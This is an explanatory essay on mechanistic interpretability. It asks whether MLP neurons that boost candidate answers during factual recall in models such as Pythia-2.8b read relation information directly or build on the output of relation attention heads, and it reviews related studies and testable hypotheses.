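# Interpreting MLP Neurons in Factual Recall: What Drives Them and Whether They Use the Relation

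## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a sentence with a fact from its training data. A typical prompt in research on it is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the expected next word is "basketball". The model scores every entry in its vocabulary, and on prompts like this the scores of many sports rise together. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied this in *Summing Up The Facts*, mainly using Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. For "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranked football first, golf third, baseball fourth and hockey sixth in its whole vocabulary.

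Part of the rise comes from the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, one of its two kinds of layer. On the Michael Jordan prompt, their summed output raises the scores of squash, skiing, surfing and rugby, among others, and it raises much the same sports whichever athlete the prompt names. Each MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons, and nobody has yet established what makes these neurons raise the scores of sports. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computation inside a trained network step by step. Stating the problem exactly requires some knowledge of how a transformer predicts the next word.

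### The residual stream

Transformers are the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles each token at its own position in the sequence. It uses a table learned in training, called the embedding, to turn each token into a vector. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

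That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this way of describing transformers. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

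Each layer of the model has an attention block and an MLP block, and both read a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that Llama models use a variant that skips the subtraction. Apart from fixed operations that one can fold into the neighbouring weights, normalisation multiplies the stream by a single number, which varies somewhat from prompt to prompt.

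### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads. They work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. The output of a head at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

head output at i = Σ_j a_ij × (x_j W_V W_O)

Here x_j is the normalised stream at position j. The attention weight a_ij is how strongly the head draws on position j when writing at position i, and the weights for each i add up to 1. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from x_j and what it writes at i, so where a head reads is set separately from what it copies. A head can carry only part of the information in the stream, because W_V first compresses the stream to a small number of dimensions, often 64 or 128.

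### MLP layers and their neurons

An MLP block applies the same function at each position separately, with no access to the other positions. The last token of the Michael Jordan prompt is "of", so an MLP layer there can respond to the name or to the word "sport" only because attention heads have moved information about them to that position.

The function is a sum with one term for each neuron. In the older design, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models share, a neuron computes

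output = f(w_in · x + b) × w_out

where x is the normalised stream, w_in is the neuron's vector of input weights, b is a constant (which many recent models leave out), f is a fixed nonlinear function and w_out is the vector of output weights. The dot product w_in · x is large when the stream points strongly in the direction of w_in. The sum w_in · x + b is the neuron's pre-activation, and the value after f is its activation. One common choice of f, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone; another, GELU, is a smooth version of the same thing. A neuron always writes along the same vector w_out, and the input determines only how much of it.

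Since the stream is a sum, w_in · x is also a sum, up to normalisation, with one term for the embedding, one for each earlier head and one for each earlier neuron. We can therefore ask which terms drive a given neuron. The order of the blocks determines which heads count as earlier. In the layout that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the attention block writes first and the MLP block of the same layer reads the result. Pythia models run the two blocks in parallel on the same state of the stream, as in the equations in Chughtai and colleagues, so a Pythia neuron can read the output of heads in earlier layers but not in its own.

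Llama models, like most language models now in use, have gated neurons, with two input weight vectors in place of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write such a neuron as

output = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Swish is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones, with a shallow dip below zero in between. This combination goes by the name SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3 among the models that have it. Google's Gemma models put GELU in place of Swish. A gated layer is still a sum with one term per neuron, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes out, so the same bookkeeping works for both designs.

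The gate complicates the question of what drives a neuron. When w_gate · x is strongly positive and w_in · x is strongly negative, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts w_out from the stream, so one neuron could raise the scores of sports on one prompt and lower them on another. The two input vectors can also detect different things. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, while w_in and w_out both correspond to the word "review". If a verb is due and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron strengthens "review". Similarly, one input vector of a sports neuron might respond to the relation and the other to a list of candidates.

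### From the stream to a score, and the direct effect of one neuron

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The score, or logit, of token t is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's column, u_t. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Chughtai and colleagues measure an answer's logit relative to the mean logit over the vocabulary.

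The column u_t is the direction in the stream that raises the score of t. For a token that stands for an answer, such as "basketball", u_t is the attribute direction. A vector that points partly along the directions for tennis, golf and squash raises all three scores when a component adds it to the stream.

Because the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, every logit splits into contributions from single components. The contribution of one component is its direct effect: what its output adds to the score without passing through any later layer. The method of calculating it has the name direct logit attribution. For a neuron at the final position,

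direct effect on t = activation × (w_out · u_t) / s

where s is the number by which the last normalisation divides the stream. Take a neuron with a pre-activation of 3, which GELU leaves at almost exactly 3, and let s be 2. With invented values for the dot products, the calculation runs as follows.

| Token | w_out · u_t | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.60 |
| squash | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75 |
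| Paris | 0.0 | 3 × 0.0 / 2 = 0.00 |

The neuron multiplies the odds of basketball against Paris by e^0.60, or about 1.8. It raises the logit of squash slightly more than that of basketball, so it multiplies the odds of basketball against squash by about 0.86. A neuron like this separates sports from cities but doesn't help pick out Michael Jordan's sport.

A head's output is a sum over source positions, so its direct effect also splits by source position. Chughtai and colleagues relied on this split, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also divides a token's score by head and source position.

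Direct logit attribution leaves out the effects a component has through later layers. It can also mislead when what a component writes doesn't stay in the residual stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents a four-layer model in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote, so a component can show a sizeable direct effect that another component cancels.

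### The parts of a fact

Chughtai and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should supply the attribute. They also define a candidate set R for each relation. An attribute belongs to R if it is the correct answer for at least one subject. Three examples come from their paper:

| Subject | Relation | Attribute | Other members of R |
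|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | plays the sport of | basketball | tennis, golf, football |
| The Eiffel Tower | is in the country of | France | Pakistan, China, Sudan |
| Germany | has capital city | Berlin | London, Rome, Canberra |

R depends only on the relation, so it is the same set for Michael Jordan as for Roger Federer. A second set, S, contains everything the model might associate with the subject, whatever the relation. For Kobe Bryant, S includes the NBA, the Lakers and the USA. The correct attribute is in both sets.

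In practice, R is a written list. GPT-4 drafted the lists for this study and the researchers filtered them by hand, but the lists have gaps. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the token that the MLP layers raise second most is "Burk", the beginning of Burkina Faso, which was missing from the list of countries. Scores apply to tokens rather than whole names, so an attribute of several tokens is scored by its first token. The researchers mostly used attributes that can be identified from that token.

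END is the last token of the prompt. The model computes its next-token scores from the residual stream at END, so any information that affects the answer must reach that position. A boosting neuron is an MLP neuron at END whose output raises the scores of many members of R.

Some attention heads do much the same. A head is a relation head for a given relation if it raises many members of R and its direct effect on the correct answer comes mostly from the relation tokens ("plays the sport of") and very little from the subject tokens. Chughtai and colleagues set the threshold at a ratio of ten to one, averaged over prompts with the same relation, and they acknowledge that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the strongest relation head writes a loose mixture of things one can play at END. It raises soccer, tennis, football, cricket and basketball, but "games"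 and "roles" rank higher than any of these sports, and it also raises "ballet" and "violin".

### The open question

MLP layers at END and relation heads thus have similar direct effects, and the MLP layers could be building on what the heads have written. Chughtai and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. In Appendix B of their paper, which lists future work, they suggest studying individual neurons rather than whole MLP layers to find which inputs make them boost the attribute directions of R. They ask, "Is the relation information being used explicitly?" Alternatively, they suggest, the neurons may "just compose directly with relation head outputs", meaning that they read what the heads have written into the stream.

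Suppose a neuron boosts the answer "squash". Before the neuron's input is computed at END, relation heads may have added vectors to the stream that point towards tennis and soccer. The stream may also contain a vector which encodes that the answer should be a sport, without promoting any particular sport. The neuron's input weights could align with either kind of vector. In both cases, the neuron would be active on prompts about athletes and inactive on prompts about capital cities, so observing when it is active can't show which kind of vector it responds to.

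The answer determines whether an explanation of factual recall should say that MLP layers amplify candidates supplied by attention heads or use the relation to produce candidates themselves. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that judgements about what a model understands should rest on which mechanisms carry out a given task. Elhage and colleagues count about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters in its MLP layers, so an explanation that covers only the attention heads leaves out most of the model.

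## What was found about MLP layers as a whole

The question about single neurons comes from Chughtai and colleagues' measurements of all the MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b taken together. That model dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer models.

The researchers wrote their prompts by hand. They report 106 prompts across ten relations, such as the sport a person plays, the capital of a country and the main nutrient in a food, although the subject counts in their table add up to 93. Existing collections of facts didn't suit them because each prompt needed a single right answer, and "The Eiffel Tower is in" could continue with either Paris or France. They also avoided facts that the model could copy from the prompt, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House. They kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens,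 and it usually ranked first. The results therefore describe successful recall of well-known facts.

### Three types of attention head

Chughtai and colleagues sorted the attention heads that write at END by which tokens their direct effect on the correct answer comes from. They call a head a relation head if the effect favours the relation tokens over the subject tokens by a ten-to-one threshold, a subject head if it favours the subject tokens by the same threshold, and a mixed head otherwise.

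Subject heads write facts about the subject even when the prompt is about a different attribute. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball" significantly. Some of these heads are very narrow. For example, head 17 in layer 22 writes "basketball" and no other sport. Head 9 in layer 21 is broader and writes "tennis" for Roger Federer, "soccer" for David Beckham and "fight" for the Colosseum.

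Relation heads have much the same outputs whatever the subject is. To check for a hidden dependence on the subject, the researchers paired prompts that had the same relation but different subjects, then replaced the outputs of the five strongest relation heads on one prompt with their outputs on the other. On prompts about an athlete's sport, the replacement did not, on average, make the model worse at naming the sport, as it should have if these heads carried information about the athlete. On country prompts, it slightly reduced the gap between the logits of the two subjects' countries.

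Mixed heads add to the answer's logit through both the subject tokens and the relation tokens. For example, head 15 in layer 22 adds 0.89 to the logit of "football" through the subject tokens of "Tom Brady plays the sport of" and 0.56 through the relation tokens. Among the ten strongest heads on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads, and 30% were mixed heads.

### What the MLP layers contribute

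Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all the MLP layers at END and calculated the direct effect of the sum. For a range of relations, the sum raised the correct answer less than it raised other members of R. As with sports, the boost for each country or capital city hardly depended on the subject.

On average across the dataset, the MLP layers supplied 30% of the correct answer's logit, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. The calculation leaves out several components that lower this logit, so the percentages are shares only of what raises it.

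The researchers also measured how much worse the model performs without each mechanism. Switching a component off completely can give misleading results, because later components often compensate for it (the hydra effect). They therefore removed only the component's direct path to the logits, so later layers still received its output but the unembedding did not. Their results cover eight of the ten relations. The last four columns give the percentage rise in loss when each mechanism's direct path is removed.

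| Relation | Loss, intact model | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | 170 | 97 | 186 | 105 |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 128 | 503 | 79 | 714 |
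| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | 112 | 578 | 146 | 249 |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | 197 | 235 | 101 | 256 |

Removing the MLP layers' direct path raises the loss by 105% (league) to 714% (university). On four of the eight relations, this increase is larger than that from removing any type of head. On "is in the country of", it is smaller than that from removing any type of head.

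The percentages depend heavily on the starting loss. The loss rises by about 1.7 on league prompts and by 1.1 on "is in the country of" prompts, although the percentage rise is twice as large for the country prompts. If the loss is the usual average negative log probability of the right answer, the sports result means that the answer's typical probability falls from about 51% to about 2%.

### Why raising every candidate helps

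A component that favours squash over basketball can still be very important for answering "basketball", because the right answer competes with the whole vocabulary and not only with other sports. Suppose a vocabulary has 20 sports and 50,000 other tokens, all with a starting logit of 0. Information about the subject adds 6 to basketball's logit, and the MLP layers add 8 to the logit of every sport. These numbers are invented, but the probabilities follow from the softmax.

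| What contributes | Logit of basketball | Logit of each other sport | Logit of every other token | Probability of basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject information only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| MLP layers only | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Both | 14 | 8 | 0 | 92% |

Subject information alone makes basketball much more likely than any other single token, but less likely than the 50,000 others combined. The MLP layers alone make it only as likely as each of 19 other sports. When the two are combined, the MLP layers raise the sports above the other tokens, and the subject information raises basketball above the other sports. This works even if the MLP layers slightly favour the wrong sports. If they add 7 to basketball's logit and 8 to each other sport's, basketball's probability is still 81%.

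Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. Several components with different outputs each raise the correct answer's score, and their sum is much more reliable than any one of them. A researcher who measures only the gap between the scores for basketball and tennis would miss this and conclude that the MLP layers contribute almost nothing, since both scores rise together. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier circuit research, which isolated how a model picks the right name in a sentence and left out how it comes to predict a name at all.

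### Common candidates and rare ones

Relation heads and MLP layers raise different members of R. On "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head raises "territory", "countries" and "country" most, followed by England, with France, Germany and Italy also in its top twenty. The MLP layers most raise Niger, "Burk" (for Burkina Faso), Georgia, "Aust" and "Eston" (for Estonia), and their top fifty doesn't include England, France, Germany or "country". Similarly, on the Stephen Hawking prompt, the strongest relation head raises "University" most and also raises Cambridge, Yale and Harvard, while the MLP layers raise Adelaide most.

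If the MLP layers simply made the relation heads' output larger, the two lists would begin with the same tokens, so the difference is evidence against the simplest kind of amplification. Neurons could still read what relation heads have written, because a neuron reads along one vector and writes along another. For example, its input weights could match the directions for England and France while its output weights point towards Estonia. The comparison is also rough, because it covers only the two strongest relation heads and because the researchers picked the relevant words by hand from each head's top fifty tokens.

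Token frequency could also explain the difference. Chughtai and colleagues note that heads with several functions generally write common attributes more strongly than rare ones, and England and France are much more common in English text than Niger and Estonia. The MLP layers might amplify all countries equally and also raise the scores of rare tokens on every prompt. Niger would then rank above France even if the country boost copied the heads' output faithfully. The word fragment "fered" is weak evidence of such a general effect, because it is in the MLP layers' top fifty for both the Eiffel Tower and Stephen Hawking prompts despite being unrelated to either. However, it is only one fragment, and the paper gives no baseline from unrelated prompts.

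How often a country or city occurs in the training data affects which answers Pythia models give. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that a country's capital was some other city, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. The models gave the true capital more often for countries that were more frequent in the training data, and they repeated the false city less often when that city was more frequent. The study traced these answers to attention heads, so it doesn't show whether the MLP layers have a frequency effect of their own.

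### Limits of the measurements

A sum over MLP layers can hide what individual neurons do. If one neuron raised the score for basketball when the subject was Michael Jordan and another lowered it by the same amount, the total would look independent of the subject even though both neurons depended on it. The sum also can't show whether a few neurons raise the scores of most sports or many neurons raise one or two each. Chughtai and colleagues expect single neurons to cover much narrower categories than the layers do together.

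The researchers studied MLP layers only at END, and mostly their direct effect. To look for indirect effects, they replaced all MLP outputs at END with those from a prompt about a different subject. On sports prompts, this made no difference on average. For some other relations, the MLP layers had a significant indirect effect, which they did not explain. For those relations, MLP layers at END may well carry information about the subject that later layers use.

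The results also come mainly from one model. The researchers also found the three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but they do not report on the MLP layers of these models. Relation heads behaved differently in Pythia-6.9b. Head 6 in layer 26 took its information only from the relation tokens, yet it promoted the answer "basketball" when the subject was Michael Jordan and "soccer" when the subject was David Beckham.

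The researchers suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the athlete to the position of the word "sport". When they tested this by blocking all attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete. Some subject information also leaks into the relation tokens in Pythia-2.8b. On "The Colosseum is in the country of", Italy ranked first in what one mixed head took from the relation tokens, but dropped to sixteenth when the researchers blocked attention to the subject from all of those tokens except the last. What a head takes from relation tokens can therefore include information about the subject, which matters when deciding what a neuron reads from that head.

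### The three-stage account and its revisions

Chughtai and colleagues were building on an account with three stages. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, derived it from about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the last subject token with many facts about the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
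3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject.

The evidence for the first stage is that cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token removed about 88% of the related words that the researchers could read from that token. Cancelling attention there removed less than 30%. To test the order of the other two stages, they used attention knockout, which stops one position from reading another across a range of layers. Stopping the last token from reading the subject tokens cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, and stopping it from reading the other tokens cut the probability by 35% to 45%. The layers where blocking mattered most were earlier for the other tokens than for the subject tokens. The researchers acknowledge that information can still leak between positions in layers outside the blocked range.

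MLP layers play a small part in the third stage. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block's update at the last token ranked the eventual answer first. At least one MLP block's update did so for 31.3%. This measure doesn't count a block that raises the answer without ranking it first, such as an MLP block that raises twenty sports but ranks squash above the correct one. The low figure is therefore compatible with the 30% share that Chughtai and colleagues found using a different measure in a different model.

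Geva and colleagues treat the relation as a query that selects one fact about the subject, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which the relation steered a subject head this way, all involving countries. In their results, the relation mostly contributes through relation heads and MLP layers, which raise the scores of candidate answers that fit it.

Later work largely agrees with earlier findings on the order in which information reaches the last token. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, replaced the last token's state with its state from another prompt, one layer at a time, in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Inserting the state from a prompt about the language of France into a prompt about its capital made the model answer "French". In Llama-3-8B, this began to work reliably at layer 10, while swapping in a different country's answer began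 to work only at layer 20. When the inserted state came from a prompt about Japan's language, the middle layers still mostly produced "French" and rarely "Japanese". The relation therefore reaches the last token in a form that isn't tied to one answer, although that form could be a list of candidate languages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which studied several languages, repeated the knockout experiment and found that both subject and relation information move to the last token in layers 10 to 20.

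The first stage has needed more revision. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One of their three tests gave a conflicting result, which they put down to the test not fully suppressing attention. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), enrichment takes several necessary steps but doesn't need most of the layers.

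Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe additive mechanisms at the last token as a refinement of the accepted account. They also trained simple linear classifiers to identify the relation from a model's internal vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers choosing among five relations were 91% accurate when given the separate outputs of attention heads and 86% accurate when given the MLP state, so a neuron could get plenty of information about the relation from the heads' outputs.

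Results from prompts with several correct answers give some support to the finding that MLP layers raise many answers together. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that MLP layers at the last token raise the scores of all the correct answers, and that deeper layers also lower the scores of answers the model has already given. It tracks only the scores of the subject and the correct answers, so it doesn't show whether wrong candidates rise as well.

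The claim that MLP layers don't favour the right answer is false for at least one kind of prompt. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, put a year before the fact, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In the four models they tested, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, upper MLP layers at the last token used the year to favour the club that was right for that date. A second route, through the subject tokens, also carried the year, and the contributions of the two routes added up. These prompts have several possible answers, each right at some date, whereas Chughtai and colleagues deliberately chose facts with only one answer.

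## Stating the hypotheses so that they can be told apart

Chughtai and colleagues raised two possibilities, and testing them on a single neuron requires defining each so that a measurement could contradict it. Both can be true of the same neuron, or both false.

### The two hypotheses

The stream at END contains plenty that has nothing to do with the relation, so it helps to define what drives a neuron by comparing two prompts. "LeBron James plays the sport of" and "LeBron James is from the country of" have the same subject and the same last word. Suppose a neuron boosts sports on the first prompt and is inactive on the second. Apart from small changes in normalisation, the difference between its two pre-activations is a sum over the earlier components c that write at END:

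z_sport − z_country = Σ_c w_in · (o_c,sport − o_c,country)

Here z is the pre-activation and o_c is the output of component c on each prompt. A component drives the neuron to the extent that its term accounts for the difference.

Direct composition is the hypothesis that relation heads drive the boosting neurons, so that the heads' terms make up most of this sum. Explicit relation use is the hypothesis that boosting neurons read a representation of the relation itself rather than a list of candidate answers. If we deleted only the part of the stream that lies along the attribute directions of R, a neuron that reads the relation would still respond differently to the two prompts, but a neuron that reads candidates would not. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and the hypotheses must be tested separately for each.

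### Route and content

Direct composition concerns the route a signal takes to the neuron, while explicit relation use concerns the signal's content. Each hypothesis can be true or false regardless of the other, so there are four possibilities.

| Route | Content: candidate answers | Content: the relation itself |
|---|---|---|
| Relation heads | A relation head adds vectors towards tennis, soccer and golf, and the neuron's input weights match them. Only direct composition is true. | A relation head also adds a vector that stands for "sport", and the neuron's input weights match that vector. Both hypotheses are true. |
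| Other components | A mixed head or an earlier neuron adds the vectors towards tennis, soccer and golf. Neither hypothesis is true. | A head that raises no sport brings the vector for "sport" to END. Only explicit relation use is true. |

Showing that relation heads drive a neuron therefore doesn't establish what the neuron reads from them, and showing that a neuron reads candidates doesn't establish where those candidates came from. They could plausibly come from mixed heads. On "Tom Brady plays the sport of", what head 30 in layer 17 takes from the relation tokens adds 1.43 to the logit of "players" and 0.69 to that of "football". Chughtai and colleagues class it as a mixed head, so a neuron that read its output would not count as an example of direct composition.

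A signal can also pass through several components. If a relation head activates an earlier neuron at END and that neuron activates the boosting neuron, the relation head affects the boosting neuron only indirectly. Direct composition, as defined here, covers only the last step, from the earlier neuron to the boosting neuron.

### The argument from the word "of"

Nine of the ten relation texts in Chughtai and colleagues' dataset end in "of"; the exception is "plays in the league called the". The embedding of "of" is the same whether the prompt asks for a sport or a capital city, so the END token alone does not identify the relation. In Pythia models, first-layer neurons run in parallel with the first attention block and receive only the embedding, so their output at END is identical for all nine relations.

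Any information at END that is specific to the relation must therefore have come through attention, either directly or through neurons that act on a head's output. This rules out one reading of explicit relation use, in which the neurons get the relation without attention heads. The hypotheses can differ only over which heads matter and what information those heads move to END.

The information that attention heads bring to END may be quite simple. All ten relation texts contain a noun for the type of answer, such as "sport", "country", "university" or "macronutrient". A head could copy a representation of that noun to END, and a neuron that responded only to the noun would seem to respond to the relation. Only a wording without the noun, such as "Michael Jordan earned his living by playing", would show whether the neuron responds to anything more general.

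The relation can also affect END by changing where a head attends. Head 2 in layer 17 copies facts about the subject, and it attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. Its output therefore depends on the relation, even though all the information it copies comes from the subject tokens. Since the stream at END determines where this head attends, it must already contain information about the relation before layer 17. The attention pattern doesn't show whether this information is a list of countries or a representation of "country".

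### What relation heads leave out and what they include

A head counts as a relation head only if it directly raises candidate answers, so the definition excludes a head that brings the relation to END without raising any of them. Such a head's output could closely match a neuron's input weights and still be nearly perpendicular to the attribute direction of every sport. It would probably raise some tokens, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, but those tokens needn't be in R. If relation heads explained little of a neuron's response, it would make sense to examine these excluded heads next.

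Relation heads write words associated with the relation as well as candidate answers. On "England has the capital city of", the seven tokens that the strongest relation head raises most are forms of "city", "metropolitan" and "urban". London comes eighth and Paris twenty-fifth. For the main nutrient in chicken, the strongest relation head puts "nutrients", "nutrient" and "nutrition" first, with "carbohydrates" eighth and "protein" tenth. A neuron could get either kind of content from such a head.

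The MLP layers promote the names of individual places on the England prompt. Their top tokens are Budapest, Oslo, Birmingham, Belfast and Cincinnati, and their top fifty don't include "city". This pattern fits both kinds of content, because a neuron's output can promote different words from those represented in its input.

The list includes Birmingham, Cincinnati and Manchester, which are not national capitals. If the neurons respond to anything beyond candidates here, it may be only the answer type (a city), not the relation between a country and its capital. Explicit relation use therefore has a weak version, in which neurons respond to the answer type, and a strong version, in which they distinguish relations that share an answer type. Chughtai and colleagues' prompts allow a comparison, because "is in the country of" and "is from the country of" both ask for a country.

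### Rival explanations

A neuron might raise many sports without responding to the relation or to candidates. It could have a fixed bias, meaning that it is active on almost every prompt and its output weights happen to favour certain words. Eight of the words listed for the MLP layers on the Stephen Hawking prompt, including Adelaide, Cincinnati, Manila and Calgary, are also among these layers' top tokens for the capital of England. Neurons that always raise place names would explain this overlap, but neurons that respond to the relation could too, because many universities are named after cities. A fixed bias can't explain the whole pattern, since the words listed for the Michael Jordan prompt are mostly sports and include no place names.

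A second possibility is that the neuron responds to the subject. Subject heads write facts about an athlete at END even when the correct answer is a country, so a neuron could detect "athlete" there and raise the logits of sports in general. The finding that MLP layers raise mostly the same sports for every athlete doesn't count against this, because all the prompts are about athletes.

The neuron might instead activate only when the subject and the relation are both right. Suppose an athlete as subject adds 2 to its pre-activation, a question about sport adds 2, and the constant b is −3. Either one alone gives −1, which ReLU turns into zero, and both together give 1. Observing the neuron only on sports prompts about athletes wouldn't reveal that both are required.

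The explanations make different predictions about how a neuron that boosts on the original prompt will respond when one part of the prompt changes.

| What the neuron responds to | New relation, same subject | New subject, same relation | New wording, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Activation falls, unless the new relation has the same candidates | Little change | Activation follows how strongly the candidates are present at END |
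| The relation itself | Activation falls, possibly even when the candidates are the same | Little change | Little change if the model still recognises the relation |
| Nothing specific (fixed bias) | No change | No change | No change, unless the neuron depends on a word such as "of" |
| The subject | Little change | Activation falls if the new subject is of another kind | Little change |
| Subject and relation together | Activation falls | Activation falls if the new subject lacks the required property | Little change if the model still recognises both |

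These predictions are for pure cases, and a real neuron may respond to several things at once. Changing the relation from sport to country is enough to rule out a fixed bias or a pure response to the subject. Separating a response to the candidates from a response to the relation requires a change that affects only one of them. A new wording might do this if the model still identified the relation but its heads promoted fewer sports. Comparing two relations with the same candidates might also work. In practice, changing the subject also slightly affects the candidates, because subject heads and mixed heads add the new subject's own sport.

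### Designs that work in small models

Theoretical work from 2026 shows that a transformer can recall facts using several of these designs. This work includes proofs that suitable weights exist and observations of what small models learn in training.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that an MLP can use the relation to select an answer. In their construction, a subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes the subject's answer for that relation as a string of +1s and −1s. The vector for relation number j is zero in all these blocks and has the number j in one extra coordinate. Attention combines the subject and relation vectors at the last position. For block number k, the MLP then computes a penalty of 2|j − k| and passes each entry v of the block through

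[v − penalty]₊ − [−v − penalty]₊

where [ ]₊ is ReLU. In block j the penalty is zero and v comes through unchanged. In every other block the penalty is at least 2, so both terms are zero and the block disappears. The same theorem provides an alternative without an MLP. It has one attention head for each relation, and head j attends to the subject and copies block j only when the prompt asks for relation j.

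The researchers trained only one-layer models with an MLP, on up to 16 relations and 4,096 subjects with randomly assigned answers. They then drew new random answers, recomputed the subject vectors to encode them and left the MLP unchanged. The models got many of the new answers right without retraining, which is strong evidence that the MLP had learned to select by relation and hadn't memorised particular facts. The experiment doesn't show that training tends to make the MLP do the selecting, because the models had a single head with fixed, uniform attention and so couldn't have learned to select with attention instead.

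This kind of selection differs from boosting. When Ravfogel and colleagues made their models too small to store all the facts, most errors gave the right subject's answer for a different relation (84% of errors with 48-dimensional embeddings). The MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b instead boost answers of the right type that belong to other subjects.

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) build a model with only attention heads. A relation head attends to the relation token and writes the sum of all the attributes of the requested type. A subject head subtracts every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. The correct answer scores 1. An attribute of the right type that belongs to another subject scores 1 − 1 = 0, an attribute of the right subject but the wrong type also scores 0, and everything else scores −1. This resembles the additive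 pattern in Pythia-2.8b, even though the constructed model has no MLP layers.

Vasudeva and colleagues also found such a relation head in a one-layer model they trained with three heads. The output of one head closely matched the sum of all attributes of the requested type. However, they report that a different random starting point can lead to a different mechanism, in which the subject head raises the subject's attributes without suppressing the others. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the heads matched the construction poorly, although the model still recalled every fact. In both the construction and the trained model, the last token is a separator that is the same for every relation. Similarly, the last token is "of" in nine of Chughtai and colleagues' ten relations.

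In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build an MLP by hand in which neurons read the subject and the relation together. Each subject, relation and answer has its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. For each pair of a subject and an answer, one neuron has input weights equal to the subject's vector plus the vectors of all the relations that link the two. It writes the answer's vector, and its activation is the square of its pre-activation. The activation is therefore 2² = 4 if the subject and the relation both match, and 1 if only one does.

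The summed output of a layer can raise every candidate answer even when each neuron involved is specific to one subject and one answer, so a broad boost doesn't require any neuron with broad output weights. In this setting, every relation has the same set of possible answers, and each answer belongs to exactly one subject. A wrong answer therefore receives 1 from a neuron that matches only the subject and 1 from a neuron that matches only the relation, 2 in total, while the right answer receives 4.

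Huang and colleagues built this MLP by hand rather than training it. They also ran a small experiment with a trained MLP and found that the attention layer learned a similar pattern. That supports their account of attention, but they don't report whether the trained neurons had the same weights as the hand-built ones.

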